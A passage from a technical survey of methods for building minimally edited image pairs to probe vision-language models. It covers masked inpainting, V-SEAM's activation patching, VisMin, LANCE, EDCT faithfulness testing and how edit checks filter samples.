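The obvious fix is to paste the original photograph over the finished edit everywhere outside the mask, this time at full resolution. Every pixel outside the mask is then identical in the two images, which removes the autoencoder's losses and the leaks between cells there. The red reflection remains because it comes from the original photograph.

The price is a seam. A decoder produced the pixels inside the outline and a camera produced those outside, and small differences in colour and sharpness meet along the edge. Avrahami and colleagues tried three ways to get rid of it:

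- Poisson blending, an older technique that fits the pasted region to its surroundings, removed the seam but often shifted the colour of the edited area. In an experiment about colour, that alters the target concept itself.
- Searching for a better latent gave an over-smoothed picture.
- Retraining the decoder for each image worked best.

The retraining adjusts the decoder's weights $\theta$ to minimise

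$$\|D_\theta(z_0)\odot m - \hat{x}\odot m\| + \lambda\,\|D_\theta(z_0)\odot(1-m) - x\odot(1-m)\|$$

where $D_\theta(z_0)$ is the decoded picture, $x$ the original photograph, $\hat{x}$ the first version of the edit and $m$ the mask at full size. The first term keeps the edit and the second restores the background, with a weight $\lambda$ of 100. It raised the time per image from 6 to 25 seconds. Bradbury and Zhong instead trained a small network to blend the latents so that the decoded result matches an ordinary pixel paste, which reduced errors near the mask's edge by up to 53%.

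For probing a VLM, a seam may still be better than a background that has changed slightly everywhere. The seam follows the object's outline in every pair, so its effect will not average out over a large sample. But its location is known, and a placebo edit that repaints the red car red with the same mask and paste should produce a similar seam. V-SEAM, NOTICE and VisMin describe neither pasting back nor a placebo edit in their procedures.

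### V-SEAM

Wang and colleagues used masked editing to produce the corrupted images for activation patching. Their questions come from GQA, a large VQA dataset whose annotations include objects, their positions and the relations between them. They used only yes/no questions. The procedure has six steps:

1. OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrites the question by changing one element, guided by ten handwritten examples. "Is the chair made of wood?" becomes "Is the chair made of metal?" People then check the new questions and drop fewer than 1%, such as those that treat "bright" as a colour.
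2. A bounding box, from GQA's annotations or an object detector, locates the object.
3. SAM, a general-purpose segmentation model, traces the object's outline.
4. PowerPaint, an inpainting model, redraws the outlined region with the rewritten question as its guide.
5. People inspect the results and discard about 10%, because the edit failed or because something outside the region changed.
6. A pair stays in the sample only if the VLM answers correctly on the original image and fails on the edited one.

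"Fails" in the last step means the model no longer gives the original answer. If the chair is now metal, "no" is the right answer about the new picture. The rule guarantees an effect to trace, but it biases the sample towards cases where the model responds to the edit.

When the original answer is no, the examples for step 1 don't seem to match the edited images. For a picture of a black shirt and the question "Is the shirt blue?", the handwritten example rewrites the question as "Is the shirt black?", which already describes the picture. Yet Wang and colleagues show edited images in which the answer to the blue-shirt question changes from no to yes. The blue shirt must have come from something other than the rewritten question.

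The sample contains 12,647 questions:

| Level | Category | What a typical question asks | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | Colour | whether a shirt is blue | 1,500 |
| Attribute | Material | whether a chair is wooden | 1,300 |
| Object | Animal | whether the picture shows a dog | 1,070 |
| Object | Vehicle | whether it shows a bike | 1,740 |
| Object | Indoor | whether it shows a mirror | 2,092 |
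| Relation | Spatial | whether a man is to the right of a horse | 1,950 |
| Relation | Action | whether a woman is holding skis | 2,995 |

Wang and colleagues support their claim that the edits make only small changes by comparing the original and edited images with LLaVA's CLIP encoder. The average cosine similarity was 0.92 for colour edits, 0.90 for indoor objects and 0.85 for actions. When a diffusion model redrew the whole picture, the similarities were 0.69, 0.62 and 0.56. Local editing clearly disturbs CLIP's representation less than redrawing everything. These scores are weaker evidence that only the target concept changed, because CLIP can give a similarity above 0.95 to photographs that plainly differ, as the MMVP pairs showed, and would give a similarity of 1 if the edit had changed nothing.

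#### What the patching found

The two models were LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP-7B, which uses a cross-attention module to condense the image before the language model receives it. Wang and colleagues divide the language model's work into three stages in both VLMs, based on the effects of restoring image and question tokens. Layers 0 to 5 process the visual information, layers 6 to 15 connect it to the words of the question, and later layers mainly process the question and the answer. The connection between image and words forms earlier for objects (roughly layers 5 to 10) than for attributes and relations (9 to 15).

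At the last token of the prompt, the most influential attention layer came before the most influential MLP block in both models (layer 16 versus 18 in LLaVA, and 13 versus 23 in InstructBLIP). The researchers then used a technique called the logit lens to translate each layer's output into the words it makes most likely. For important attention layers, these were cues such as "hold", "woman" and "ski", while for MLP layers they were "yes" or "no". The researchers interpret this to mean that attention retrieves the evidence and the MLP blocks turn it into a decision.

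The reported measure is the change in the correct answer's logit alone, not the logit difference that Zhang and Nanda recommend, so a block that raises "yes" and "no" equally would look important even though it doesn't favor the correct answer. MLP blocks in late layers may do this by promoting yes/no words in general.

#### Rescaling attention heads

The best-known numbers from V-SEAM come from a second experiment, in which Wang and colleagues removed each attention head in turn by replacing its output with the average of the other heads in its layer. They labelled the ten heads whose removal most reduced the probability of right answers "positive", and the ten whose removal most helped on questions the model had got wrong "negative". They then amplified the positive heads by up to a factor of two and weakened the negative ones, in some cases to zero, without retraining the model.

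| Treatment | LLaVA, % correct | InstructBLIP, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.72 | 87.04 |
| Ten random heads removed | 84.57 | 87.29 |
| Ten positive heads removed | 82.34 | 82.26 |
| Ten negative heads removed | 88.51 | 90.85 |
| Rescaling | 89.48 | 91.65 |

These averages leave out the indoor objects. With them, rescaling takes LLaVA from 83.57 to 89.05 and InstructBLIP from 86.61 to 91.73.

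In the control, removing ten arbitrary heads made almost no difference, so the chosen heads are special in some way. But Wang and colleagues chose them from about a thousand heads by their effect on the same questions they then used to measure accuracy. Choosing them this way would produce some gain even if the heads did nothing of general use. Choosing the heads on a small sample is a fairer test. With 10% of the questions, LLaVA's average rose by 2.7 points instead of 5.5, and with 20% it rose by 4.9. These results are reassuring, although the test set still included the questions used to choose the heads.

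The gains are smaller on other datasets. Heads chosen on GQA improved accuracy by about 1 to 3 points on COCO-QA and by 1 to 2 points on POPE, a set of yes/no questions about which objects are present. Some of the improvement on POPE seems to come from answering yes more often. On its "popular" questions, half of which have yes as the right answer, LLaVA's accuracy rose from 85.8% to 86.6%, and the share of present objects it recognized rose from 76.7% to 79.8%. Its false alarm rate must therefore also have risen, from about 5% to between 6% and 7%.

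The formulas that score the heads use only the original photographs, not the edited images. The jump from 84.72 to 89.48 therefore isn't evidence that masked editing isolates a concept, though it may be a useful result about attention heads.

### NOTICE's trial with Stable Diffusion

Golovanevsky and colleagues based their main results on pairs of photographs, but they also tried masked editing as an alternative. They used Stable Diffusion 2's inpainting model to replace the subject, verb or object in clean photographs from SVO-Probes, inside a mask that followed a contour. One edit changed a man sitting on sand to a man sitting on a chair. The prompt was always "a picture of" followed by the new subject, verb and object. They used a guidance scale of 8 and set the DDIM value, presumably the number of denoising steps, to 120.

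They judge the resulting patching maps for BLIP to be very similar to those from photograph pairs, with the same emphasis on middle layers. The similarity is encouraging for both methods, but they compared whole layers, and their main claims rest on individual heads.

The images varied in quality. Some edits gave people extra fingers, and the paper shows failed edits for subjects, verbs and objects. Common words such as "grass" worked better than unusual ones such as "meadow". Golovanevsky and colleagues report no success rate, so it is hard to estimate how many images would have to be discarded to get a usable set. The prompt may be part of the problem, because it describes a whole scene but the model can draw only inside the mask. V-SEAM's rewritten questions also describe more than the edited region, whereas VisMin gives its inpainting model only the new phrase, such as "a doll".

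### How VisMin builds and checks its pairs

VisMin covers four types of change: objects, attributes, counts and spatial relations. For objects and attributes, Awal and colleagues start from captioned photographs in COCO. A language model suggests five edits to each caption, such as changing the dog in "A dog in the middle of the couch" to a doll. A second pass through the language model removes 40% of the suggestions as implausible or not minimal. Grounding-DINO, which finds objects from a text description, supplies the mask, and the inpainting version of Stable Diffusion XL redraws the region inside it.

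The images for counts and relations do not start from photographs, because no suitable set of human-written captions describing counts and relations was available. A language model generates a scene description and a layout of boxes, and a layout-based diffusion model draws the scene. To change a relation, the program cuts out two objects, swaps their positions and uses another model, GLIGEN, to insert them into the scene. To change a count, it always removes objects, using LaMa, which is not a diffusion model. LaMa seems a wise choice because diffusion inpainting sometimes fills a hole with unrequested objects, a problem that *Towards Enhanced Image Inpainting* (Wang et al., 2025) tries to reduce.

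Next, a language model writes questions about what should and shouldn't have changed, and LLaVA-7B answers them from both the edited region and the whole picture. This automatic check removes 75% of the images. It is a reasonable filter for a benchmark but would be a poor one for studying LLaVA itself, because it discards the edits that LLaVA misreads.

The survivors go to crowd workers for four rounds of checks, and at least four out of five workers have to agree in each round. They judge whether the picture looks natural and matches its caption, whether it shows the requested edit without additional changes, whether the edit instruction is minimal, and whether the new caption follows it. The acceptance rates in the four rounds were 26%, 80%, 84% and 95%. Combined with the automatic filter, they imply that only about 4% of the generated images reach the benchmark. The rates for the two questions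 that concern the picture itself differ by type in an interesting way:

| Type of change | Starting image | Looks natural, % | Requested edit only, % | Pairs in benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | photograph | 80 | 79 | 294 |
| Object | photograph | 64 | 81 | 579 |
| Count | generated | 41 | 81 | 589 |
| Spatial relation | generated | 22 | 78 | 622 |

The naturalness scores partly reflect the starting images, so we can't attribute the low score for relations to the edits alone. The rejection rate in the next column is more worrying. After an automatic filter and a naturalness check, workers still rejected about one edit in five for failing to make the requested change or for changing something else. V-SEAM's inspectors rejected only 10%, without an automatic filter beforehand. Its precise outlines may produce cleaner edits, or its inspectors may have been more lenient. The two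 studies used different editors and standards, so the rates can't show which explanation is right.

In the finished benchmark, a model has to match two images with two captions. In 2024, GPT-4o matched everything correctly in 93% of the object pairs and 87% of the attribute pairs, but in only 47% of the pairs about spatial relations. People scored 76% on the relation pairs, so most of those images are readable even though they are artificial.

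### Which concepts fit inside a mask

A mask works best when the edit affects only the object, as changes to colour and material usually do. When a wooden chair becomes metal, its outline can stay the same, and nothing else in the room needs to change except reflections. The object's size also matters. One of V-SEAM's example questions is "Is the sky blue?" A mask over the sky may cover half the photograph, and changing the sky's colour should also change the light on the ground, which is outside the mask.

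Masked editing can change an object's identity if the new object is about the same shape as the old one. It can replace a dog on a sofa with a cat, for example, but not with a giraffe. Awal and colleagues require that a replacement fit within the original object's region. If the mask follows the dog's exact outline, as SAM's would, the editor has to fit the cat into that outline. A looser mask avoids this but includes some of the sofa. *FlexEdit* combines the regions of the old and new objects, so the mask is only as large as the replacement requires.

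Actions are much harder to edit. To change "riding the horse" to "feeding the horse", the editor has to show the rider standing in front of the horse with a hand held out, and fill in the part of the horse that the rider was covering. The mask must contain the person, much of the horse and some of the ground. The editor can then change anything inside it, including the person's face and clothes, and patching will pick up any component that responds to those changes. NOTICE's example of the man on the sand has the same problem, since people sit differently on a chair.

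Changing a spatial relation takes two edits. To move a man from the right of a horse to the left, an editor must fill the hole where he stood and add a new figure on the other side, with the correct scale and lighting. VisMin's instructions for editing objects in photographs rule out changes to actions, positions, numbers and sizes.

V-SEAM has no such rule, and relations make up 39% of its questions. Its similarity scores suggest that action edits change the picture more than colour edits do. This complicates the finding that relations engage later layers than objects, because the edits differ in size as well as in kind. Size can't be the whole explanation, since attributes, which include the smaller colour edits, also engage the later layers. But the results for attributes are better supported than those for relations.

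A more recent benchmark, *MinCU* (Mu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), edits images without a mask. It covers the same four types of change as VisMin, but makes all of them in photographs by sending a written request to Google's image editor Nano Banana 2. An automatic check removed about 12.5% of some 13,800 edited images. Two annotators then reviewed the rest, and roughly 15% of those were removed because the annotators did not both rate the pair "excellent". These losses are far smaller than VisMin's, even though some of the edits move objects around the scene. But an editor that works from a written request returns an entirely new image, and no blending rule keeps the background the same as in the original.

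## Rewriting the image from a text instruction and checking the result

With a whole-image editor, the experimenter writes a request such as "make the car green" and doesn't have to work out beforehand which pixels need to change. This avoids several problems with masks. The editor can update reflections and shadows to match the change, and it can take a rider off a horse because it can redraw the horse and the ground too.

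Because the editor may change any pixel, the experimenter has to find and discard bad edits afterwards. Discarding edits is now cheap. One commercial editor returns an edited image in about four seconds for 1.5 cents, according to Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026), so a researcher can make ten versions of every picture and keep the best. The result then depends on the edit check, the test used to choose which versions to keep.

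Some evidence suggests that editing gives closer pairs than searching through photographs. In *SafetyPairs*, Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025) edited unsafe images, such as ones showing weapons or blood, to make them safe. They then used the CLIP encoder of LLaVA-1.5 to measure how similar the two images in each pair were. On average, the edited pairs were closer than pairs made by matching images from the source collection with the most similar ones of the opposite label. Failed edits are unlikely to explain this, because they had inspected the edited pairs by hand.

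### Turning a photograph back into noise

The first editors of this kind used ordinary text-to-image models, which start from random noise. To edit a photograph with one, a program must first find the noise from which the model would have produced that photograph, a process called inversion.

The usual method builds on DDIM, a way of running the denoising steps without adding fresh randomness. In the notation used earlier, one step is

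$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon(x_t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}} + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon(x_t)$$

The fraction is the model's current estimate of the finished image, and the last term adds back the smaller amount of noise for the next step. The same starting noise always leads to the same picture, so in principle one can run the steps backwards, from picture to noise.

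In practice, DDIM inversion is only approximate. Computing $x_t$ from $x_{t-1}$ requires the noise prediction $\epsilon(x_t)$, but $x_t$ is not yet known, so the program uses $\epsilon(x_{t-1})$ instead. Predictions at neighbouring steps are similar, so each error is small, but the errors accumulate from step to step, and strong guidance amplifies them. When the program denoises again, it may return a slightly different car in a slightly different street, even without an edit.

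Null-text inversion corrects this drift. The program first inverts the photograph with weak guidance and saves the whole path of intermediate images $z_t$. It then denoises with the usual strong guidance, and at each step it adjusts the embedding of the empty prompt, $\varnothing_t$, to return to the saved path:

$$\min_{\varnothing_t}\; \lVert z_{t-1} - S_{t-1}(\hat z_t, \varnothing_t, c)\rVert^2$$

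Here $\hat z_t$ is the current image on the strongly guided path, $c$ is the caption and $S$ is one denoising step. The model's weights and the caption stay fixed in this step, so the caption can still be changed to make the edit. The photograph still passes through the autoencoder and loses the same detail as before.

Inversion recovers the photograph but doesn't by itself preserve the scene during an edit. In *COCO-Counterfactuals*, Le, Lal and Howard give the example of a small child lounging with a remote in his hand. If "remote" is changed to "toy" in the prompt, Stable Diffusion may also change the child's face, his pose, the colour of his clothes and the background. Prompt-to-Prompt reduces these changes by reusing the model's cross-attention maps, which show where in the image each word is attended to. It saves the maps from the first caption and inserts them when generating from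 the second, so the toy appears where the remote was and the rest of the layout stays roughly the same.

The user must choose how many steps the two runs share the maps for. If they share them for most of the process, the scene stays the same but the toy may never appear. With less sharing, the toy appears but the child may change too. The best setting depends on the edit, and a new background needs less sharing than a new object in the hand.

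### LANCE and COCO-Counterfactuals

*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra et al., 2023) combined null-text inversion with Prompt-to-Prompt to test image classifiers. One model captioned a photograph, and a fine-tuned language model changed a single element of the caption: the subject, the object, the background, an adjective, or the medium (from a photo to a painting or sculpture). Stable Diffusion then edited the photograph to match. The edits left the labelled object unchanged, so a robust classifier should have given the same answer. For a photograph of huskies pulling a sled, a ResNet-50's top prediction was "dogsled", but it changed to "standard schnauzer" when the huskies were replaced with schnauzers.

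Two filters worked on the captions. One removed edits close in meaning to the correct label, and the other removed edits that hardly changed the original phrase. For the images, the program tried a range of attention-sharing settings and scored the results with CLIP's directional similarity:

$$\frac{(E_T(c')-E_T(c))\cdot(E_I(x')-E_I(x))}{\lVert E_T(c')-E_T(c)\rVert\;\lVert E_I(x')-E_I(x)\rVert}$$

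where $E_T$ and $E_I$ are CLIP's text and image encoders, $c$ and $x$ the original caption and image, and $c'$ and $x'$ the edited ones. The score is high if the image has moved in the same direction as the caption. An unrequested change lowers it, but only if CLIP registers that change. The edited image also had to match the new caption better than the old one.

Prabhu and colleagues included a control that most later studies lack. They inverted each photograph and regenerated it with its original caption, which makes it a placebo edit. Here is the share of images that four classifiers labelled correctly, on 15 ImageNet classes for which classifiers tend to rely on context:

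| Classifier | Original, % | Regenerated without an edit, % | Edited, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9 | 79.9 | 74.0 |
| ViT-B | 85.4 | 85.4 | 79.0 |
| ConvNeXt | 85.4 | 85.2 | 81.2 |
| CLIP | 56.3 | 55.9 | 48.3 |

Inversion and decoding alone barely reduced these classifiers' accuracy. However, this control can't detect damage that occurs only when the caption changes, and some edits did cause such damage. When the edit turned a woman into a lifeguard, the generator also altered her apparent gender and made her muscular. Turning people into athletes changed their apparent race. If a classifier's answer changes after such an edit, the change in occupation may not be the cause.

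Fifteen people rated a sample of 50 edits on scales from 1 to 5. The edits scored 4.5 for making only relevant changes, 4.2 for realism and 3.7 for carrying out the edit. Background edits scored lowest for carrying out the edit (3.3), partly because the generator sometimes altered the wrong region. The original label remained plausible in 95% of the images. In one failure, the picture was labelled "space bar" and the generator replaced the typewriter with a stapler.

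Le and colleagues avoided inversion by generating both images. They took 25,014 captions from COCO, replaced one noun in each, and kept 24,508 caption pairs that read naturally and were similar but not too similar. For each caption pair, they used Prompt-to-Prompt to generate 100 candidate image pairs, choosing the amount of attention sharing at random. They discarded candidates in which either image had a CLIP similarity below 0.2 with its own caption, then kept the remaining candidate with the highest directional similarity. This left 17,410 image pairs out of about 2.45 million candidates.

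Annotators then saw each image with both captions and chose the one that fitted better, or "both" or "neither". They picked the right caption for 79% of the images made from original captions but for only 67% of those made from altered ones. For 18% of the images made from altered captions, they chose the original caption instead. Le and colleagues suggest that the shared attention may have kept the second image too close to the first. So even the image that CLIP scored highest out of 100 attempts often failed to show a change that people could see. The annotators also compared images only with captions, so we learn little from their choices about whether the child's face and clothes stayed the same.

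A CLIP filter may discard good edits that a CLIP encoder can barely distinguish from the originals, which is a drawback when studying VLMs that use this encoder. VisMin's LLaVA filter has the same drawback for studying LLaVA.

### Instruction editors

In both of these methods the user describes the finished picture, whereas InstructPix2Pix (2022) accepts an instruction such as "make the car green". Its developers had GPT-3 write captions, edits and instructions, and used Prompt-to-Prompt to draw about 450,000 matching pairs of images. They trained a version of Stable Diffusion on these pairs to produce the edited image from the original and the instruction. It needs no inversion or caption, but it also learned from any unrequested changes in the pairs that Prompt-to-Prompt drew.

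Researchers now use editors that follow the same principle with larger networks and better training data. They include FLUX.2 from Black Forest Labs, Google's Gemini Image (better known as Nano Banana) and Alibaba's Qwen-Image. Some use flow matching, a close relative of diffusion in which the network learns the direction from noise towards an image. FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image turn the original photograph into tokens that every part of the new image can attend to. Google sells Gemini Image as a service, so outside researchers see only its output.

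The new image still starts as noise. The network has learned to reproduce the street when the request mentions only the car, but it generates the street again rather than copying it, and a decoder then turns the result into pixels. Even a very good copy will differ slightly from the original in almost every pixel. The frame may change as well. In the pipeline from *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (Sun, Ji and colleagues, 2026), Qwen-Image-3.0 returned every picture as a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel square, so any photograph that isn't square has to be stretched, cropped or extended.

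This is a bigger problem for activation patching than for comparing answers. If the scene shifts by a few dozen pixels, the visual token that covered the car door may now cover the window. Some VLMs also adjust the number of visual tokens to the size of the image, so if the edit changes the size, the tokens may no longer correspond one to one. The experimenter can resize and align the images first, or patch only at the text positions. V-SEAM's masked edits didn't have this problem. The studies of whole-image editing described here all compare outputs.

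By late 2026, commercial editors had begun to combine the two approaches. FLUX 3.1 Image accepts both a mask and an instruction, and Black Forest Labs says that everything outside the mask stays intact. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) describes a smaller model that can confine an edit to a box. Loupia (2026), in *Google lance Nano Banana 2.1*, reports that Google's latest editor retouches a chosen area more finely than its predecessor, and Gangwar (2026), in *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text*, describes it as less likely to make unrequested edits. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) also advertises more precise editing. These claims come from product announcements and news reports, not measurements. A researcher can test the claim about masks by subtracting the original image from the edited one and checking that the difference outside the mask is zero.

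Downloadable models also make research easier to reproduce. If a company alters or withdraws an editor that it offers only as a service, nobody can repeat the edits exactly. FLUX 3 Image Klein and Alibaba's Qwen Image 2.1 both have open weights. The Qwen model runs on a gaming graphics card, according to Martindale (2026) in *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana*.

### Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing

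With an editor that accepts any request, the experimenter no longer has to fix the target concept in advance. Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, let the VLM's own explanation determine it. If a model answers "rugby" and gives the oval ball as its reason, they change the ball. Their method, EDCT, works like this:

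1. The VLM answers a question about an image and then, in the same conversation, explains its answer.
2. A language model extracts up to two visual concepts from the explanation, such as the shape of the ball.
3. The same language model writes an instruction for each concept, stating what to keep, what to change, how to blend it in and what to avoid.
4. An image editor carries out the instruction, and an automatic check accepts or rejects the result.
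5. The VLM answers and explains again, this time about the edited image.
6. The language model, now acting as judge, gives one mark for the answer and one for the explanation.

Each mark is 0 or 1, and an edit's consistency score is the product of its marks. The model's overall score is the average over all edits. When there are two concepts, the editor applies the second change to the result of the first, so unintended changes can build up.

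The answer doesn't always have to change after an edit. If a model recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen, and the editor removes the headlights, "car" is still right, but the new explanation must no longer mention headlights. This rule is sensible because an explanation can list several sufficient reasons without any one being necessary. However, it is difficult for the judge to decide whether the remaining evidence supports the old answer.

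In the rugby example, the instruction replaced the ball on the tee with a round soccer ball. The VLM still answered "rugby" and again cited the ball's oval shape, so it scored 0. In another case, the editor gave a domestic shorthair cat the markings of a Siamese. The VLM changed its answer and described the new coat, so it scored 1.

Ding and colleagues assembled 300 image-question pairs: 160 that require general knowledge, 80 driving scenes and 60 questions about the position and orientation of objects. They tested six VLMs:

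| VLM | Answer consistent after one edit | Explanation consistent after one edit | Overall consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| GLM-4.6V-106B | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

Even the best model gave a consistent answer and explanation for only about 60% of edits. Explanations scored lower than answers in every row, so models sometimes updated the answer but still cited something that was no longer in the image. All six models scored lowest on the spatial questions, from 0.22 for Gemma to 0.43 for Gemini.

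The ranking is less reliable than the general finding. Each model's explanations determine the edits it is tested on, so a model that cites large, obvious features may get an easier test than one that cites a detail. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty may vary between models. Five runs of the whole procedure with Gemini gave a mean of 0.578, and the standard deviation of 0.036 was larger than Gemini's lead over GLM.

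They also treat a failing score as evidence that the explanation and the image don't agree, and a passing score as evidence only that this edit exposed no inconsistency. Neither score shows which computation inside the network produced the answer.

#### Swapping the editor and the judge

To see how far the result depends on the tools, Ding and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with two editors and two language models:

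| Language model | Editor | Gemini 2.5 Flash's consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Gemini 3 Pro Image | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-235B | FLUX.2 Max | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro Image | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | FLUX.2 Max | 0.54 |

Replacing the editor changed the score by 0.01, while replacing the language model changed it by 0.06 to 0.08. GPT-5.2 may be a stricter judge, but it may also have set harder tests, because the language model also chooses the concepts and writes the instructions. The average score seems to depend little on the editor, but the two editors may still have led to different verdicts on individual images, since disagreements in opposite directions would cancel out in the average.

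*Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar, 2025) used an earlier version of the method and showed the same pattern on 120 questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked first among five VLMs, scoring 0.674 with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. Its score fell to 0.555 with Qwen3-235B as the judge and the same editor. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have been more lenient toward a model from its own family, although here too the judge also wrote the edits.

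That version had no edit check. Its prompt required each instruction to change a single element, but one of its examples broke this rule by turning a male firefighter into a woman and replacing his hose with a cello. The corresponding example in the 2026 prompt keeps the firefighter and changes only the hose.

### EDCT's edit check

The check added in 2026 measures where the picture changed. It has five steps:

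1. A language model reads the instruction and names the type of edit and its target, such as "modify" and "ball".
2. An object detector finds the target and SAM 2 traces its outline. It uses the original image for changes and removals, and the edited image for additions. The program widens the outline slightly to make a mask.
3. The program aligns the edited image with the original by matching distinctive points and then correcting small local shifts.
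4. It marks a pixel as changed if its colour and edges differ by more than a set amount, or if the local structure around it is too dissimilar.
5. The edit passes if more than 10% of the pixels inside the mask have changed and fewer than 30% of those outside have.

With $M$ for the mask, $\overline{M}$ for the rest of the image and $\Delta(p)$ equal to 1 for a changed pixel and 0 otherwise, the rule is

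$$\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{p\in M}\Delta(p) > 0.10 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{|\overline{M}|}\sum_{p\in \overline{M}}\Delta(p) < 0.30$$

An edit that fails gets one retry, which rescues about 20% of the failures. The study drops the rest.

Some allowance outside the mask is necessary for shadows and reflections to follow the object, but 30% is generous. If the car fills a tenth of the picture, the editor may change up to 27% of the whole image outside the car, almost three times the car's area. It could replace the sky, or repaint the house fronts and add a pedestrian. The rule counts pixels regardless of what they show, so a corrected reflection and a new pedestrian of the same size count equally.

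The count misses other changes entirely. A faint tint over the entire street may stay below the threshold at every pixel. Alignment removes small shifts before the comparison, but the VLM receives the unaligned image. Inside the mask, the editor can replace the car with one of a different make.

The check also doesn't measure whether the edit followed the instruction. If the editor had replaced the rugby ball with another oval ball, enough pixels might have changed for the edit to pass. The judge wouldn't have caught the error either, because it works from the text of the instruction and is prompted to assume that the edit succeeded. A VLM that correctly reported an oval ball would then have scored 0. This may explain some of the low scores on spatial questions, if editors struggle to turn an object around.

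Ding and colleagues compared the check with the verdicts of two annotators on 128 edits. It agreed with the first on 115 (89.8%) and with the second on 122 (95.3%), while the annotators agreed with each other on 111 (86.7%). The check's high rates partly reflect the fact that most of the edits were good. The second annotator found 112 edits valid and clear enough to score, so a check that accepted everything would have agreed with that annotator at least 87.5% of the time. The first annotator found 100 such edits, which makes the equivalent figure at least 78%.

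One annotator left 28 of the 128 edits unscored and the other left 16, because the edit was invalid, they couldn't assess it, or they didn't complete the form. The study treats these scores as missing. Both annotators scored 100 of the edits and agreed on the VLM's consistency in 88. The automatic judge matched them in 83 of those 88.

However, bad edits probably don't account for the main result. The check and the first annotator disagreed about the validity of 13 edits, so by that annotator's standard the check wrongly accepted at most 13 of 128, or about 10%. Even if the judge had counted all 13 against the VLM, correcting for them would raise a score of 0.60 only to about 0.70. This estimate leaves out small changes that people overlook but a VLM may not.

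### How many edits survive

Other researchers check what the image shows instead of counting pixels. For each edit in SafetyPairs, a language model wrote roughly five yes/no questions, some about facts that should have changed and some about facts that should have stayed the same. GPT-4o answered them from the edited image, and the edit was rejected if any answer was wrong. In one example, this caught an unnecessary change to a flag.

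Helbling and colleagues used FLUX.1 Kontext, a predecessor of FLUX.2, and made four versions of each image at a time, with up to three rounds of new instructions. The questions eliminated 72% of the edits. The researchers then checked the remaining edits themselves and rejected 23% of those, which left about 22% of all attempts. Since each image had several attempts, they still obtained 1,510 pairs. They edited only from unsafe to safe, because usually one thing makes a picture unsafe, whereas a safe picture can become unsafe in many ways.

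Without the manual stage, nearly a quarter of the pairs in the benchmark would have been wrong despite passing a fairly detailed automatic test. That test should have favoured GPT-4o, one of the models under study, because it kept images whose details GPT-4o had read as expected. GPT-4o still classified only 63% of the images correctly as safe or unsafe, compared with 68% on the source dataset.

Sun and colleagues instead wanted to train a small VLM to respond to visual evidence as a stronger teacher does, so they needed pairs of images for which the same multiple-choice question has different answers. A VLM picked a wrong option that a single local edit could make true and wrote the instruction for that edit. Qwen-Image-3.0 completed 4,396 of 5,079 edits, for about 643 yuan in total. A VLM then compared the two images in each pair and accepted 2,959 pairs, or 58% of the edits attempted.

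These rates are hard to compare with one another because the checks differ so much:

| Dataset | Editor | Check | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | Stable Diffusion with Prompt-to-Prompt | CLIP | 71% of caption pairs, best of 100 attempts |
| Helbling and colleagues | FLUX.1 Kontext | GPT-4o, then the researchers | 22% of edits |
| Sun and colleagues | Qwen-Image-3.0 | a VLM | 58% of edits |
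| MinCU | Nano Banana 2 | automatic check, then two annotators | about 74% of edits |

MinCU's figure is the most encouraging because its human check was strict, and it suggests that editing models have improved considerably since 2023. SafetyPairs used an older model and edited violent and otherwise disturbing pictures, which may be harder to edit.

Rejecting bad edits also changes the sample. The remaining pairs show concepts that the editor can draw and the checker can recognise, which are probably the common ones. The results of Sun and colleagues may show this effect. On their test set, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 answered 62% of the questions correctly for the original photographs and 79% for the edited ones. The far larger DeepSeek-V4.1 scored 54% and 80%. Their instructions required the new answer to be unambiguous, and the verifier kept only edits in which the change was clear.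 The original photographs did not have to pass a comparable test, so the edited images may have been easier to read.

A second possibility is that the VLM relied on plausibility. The planning model chose a wrong option that was plausible for the scene, and such a VLM might pick that option for both images, making it wrong about the original and right about the edit. DeepSeek-V4.1 was right on both images in 43.4% of pairs, almost exactly the rate expected if success on one image were independent of success on the other (0.544 × 0.796 = 0.433). Some questions are normally easier than others, which should raise the rate above that, but a habit of choosing the same option for both images would lower it again.

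## Making the change without a generative model

Generative edits need checking because nobody knows in advance what the editor will change. An experimenter can avoid this problem by using an operation with a known effect, such as shifting a hue, resizing an object, or re-rendering a computer-generated scene with one setting changed. The formula or program specifies the whole change, so the experimenter can list every difference between the two images.

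Known operations also work as well on unusual concepts as on common ones. A program that shifts hues, for example, will turn a strawberry blue as easily as pink. Image generators, however, tend to produce familiar images. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) used Google's Gemini to make images that contradict expectations, and only 80 of 158 candidates for a task about the direction of objects were good enough to keep. Some of the rejected images were merely ambiguous or badly drawn, but the paper describes the rate as consistent with a bias towards familiar attributes.

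### What a hue shift changes

The HSV system describes each pixel by its hue (an angle on the colour wheel), its saturation (how vivid the colour is) and its value (the level of the strongest of the red, green and blue channels). Inside the mask, a hue shift makes the change

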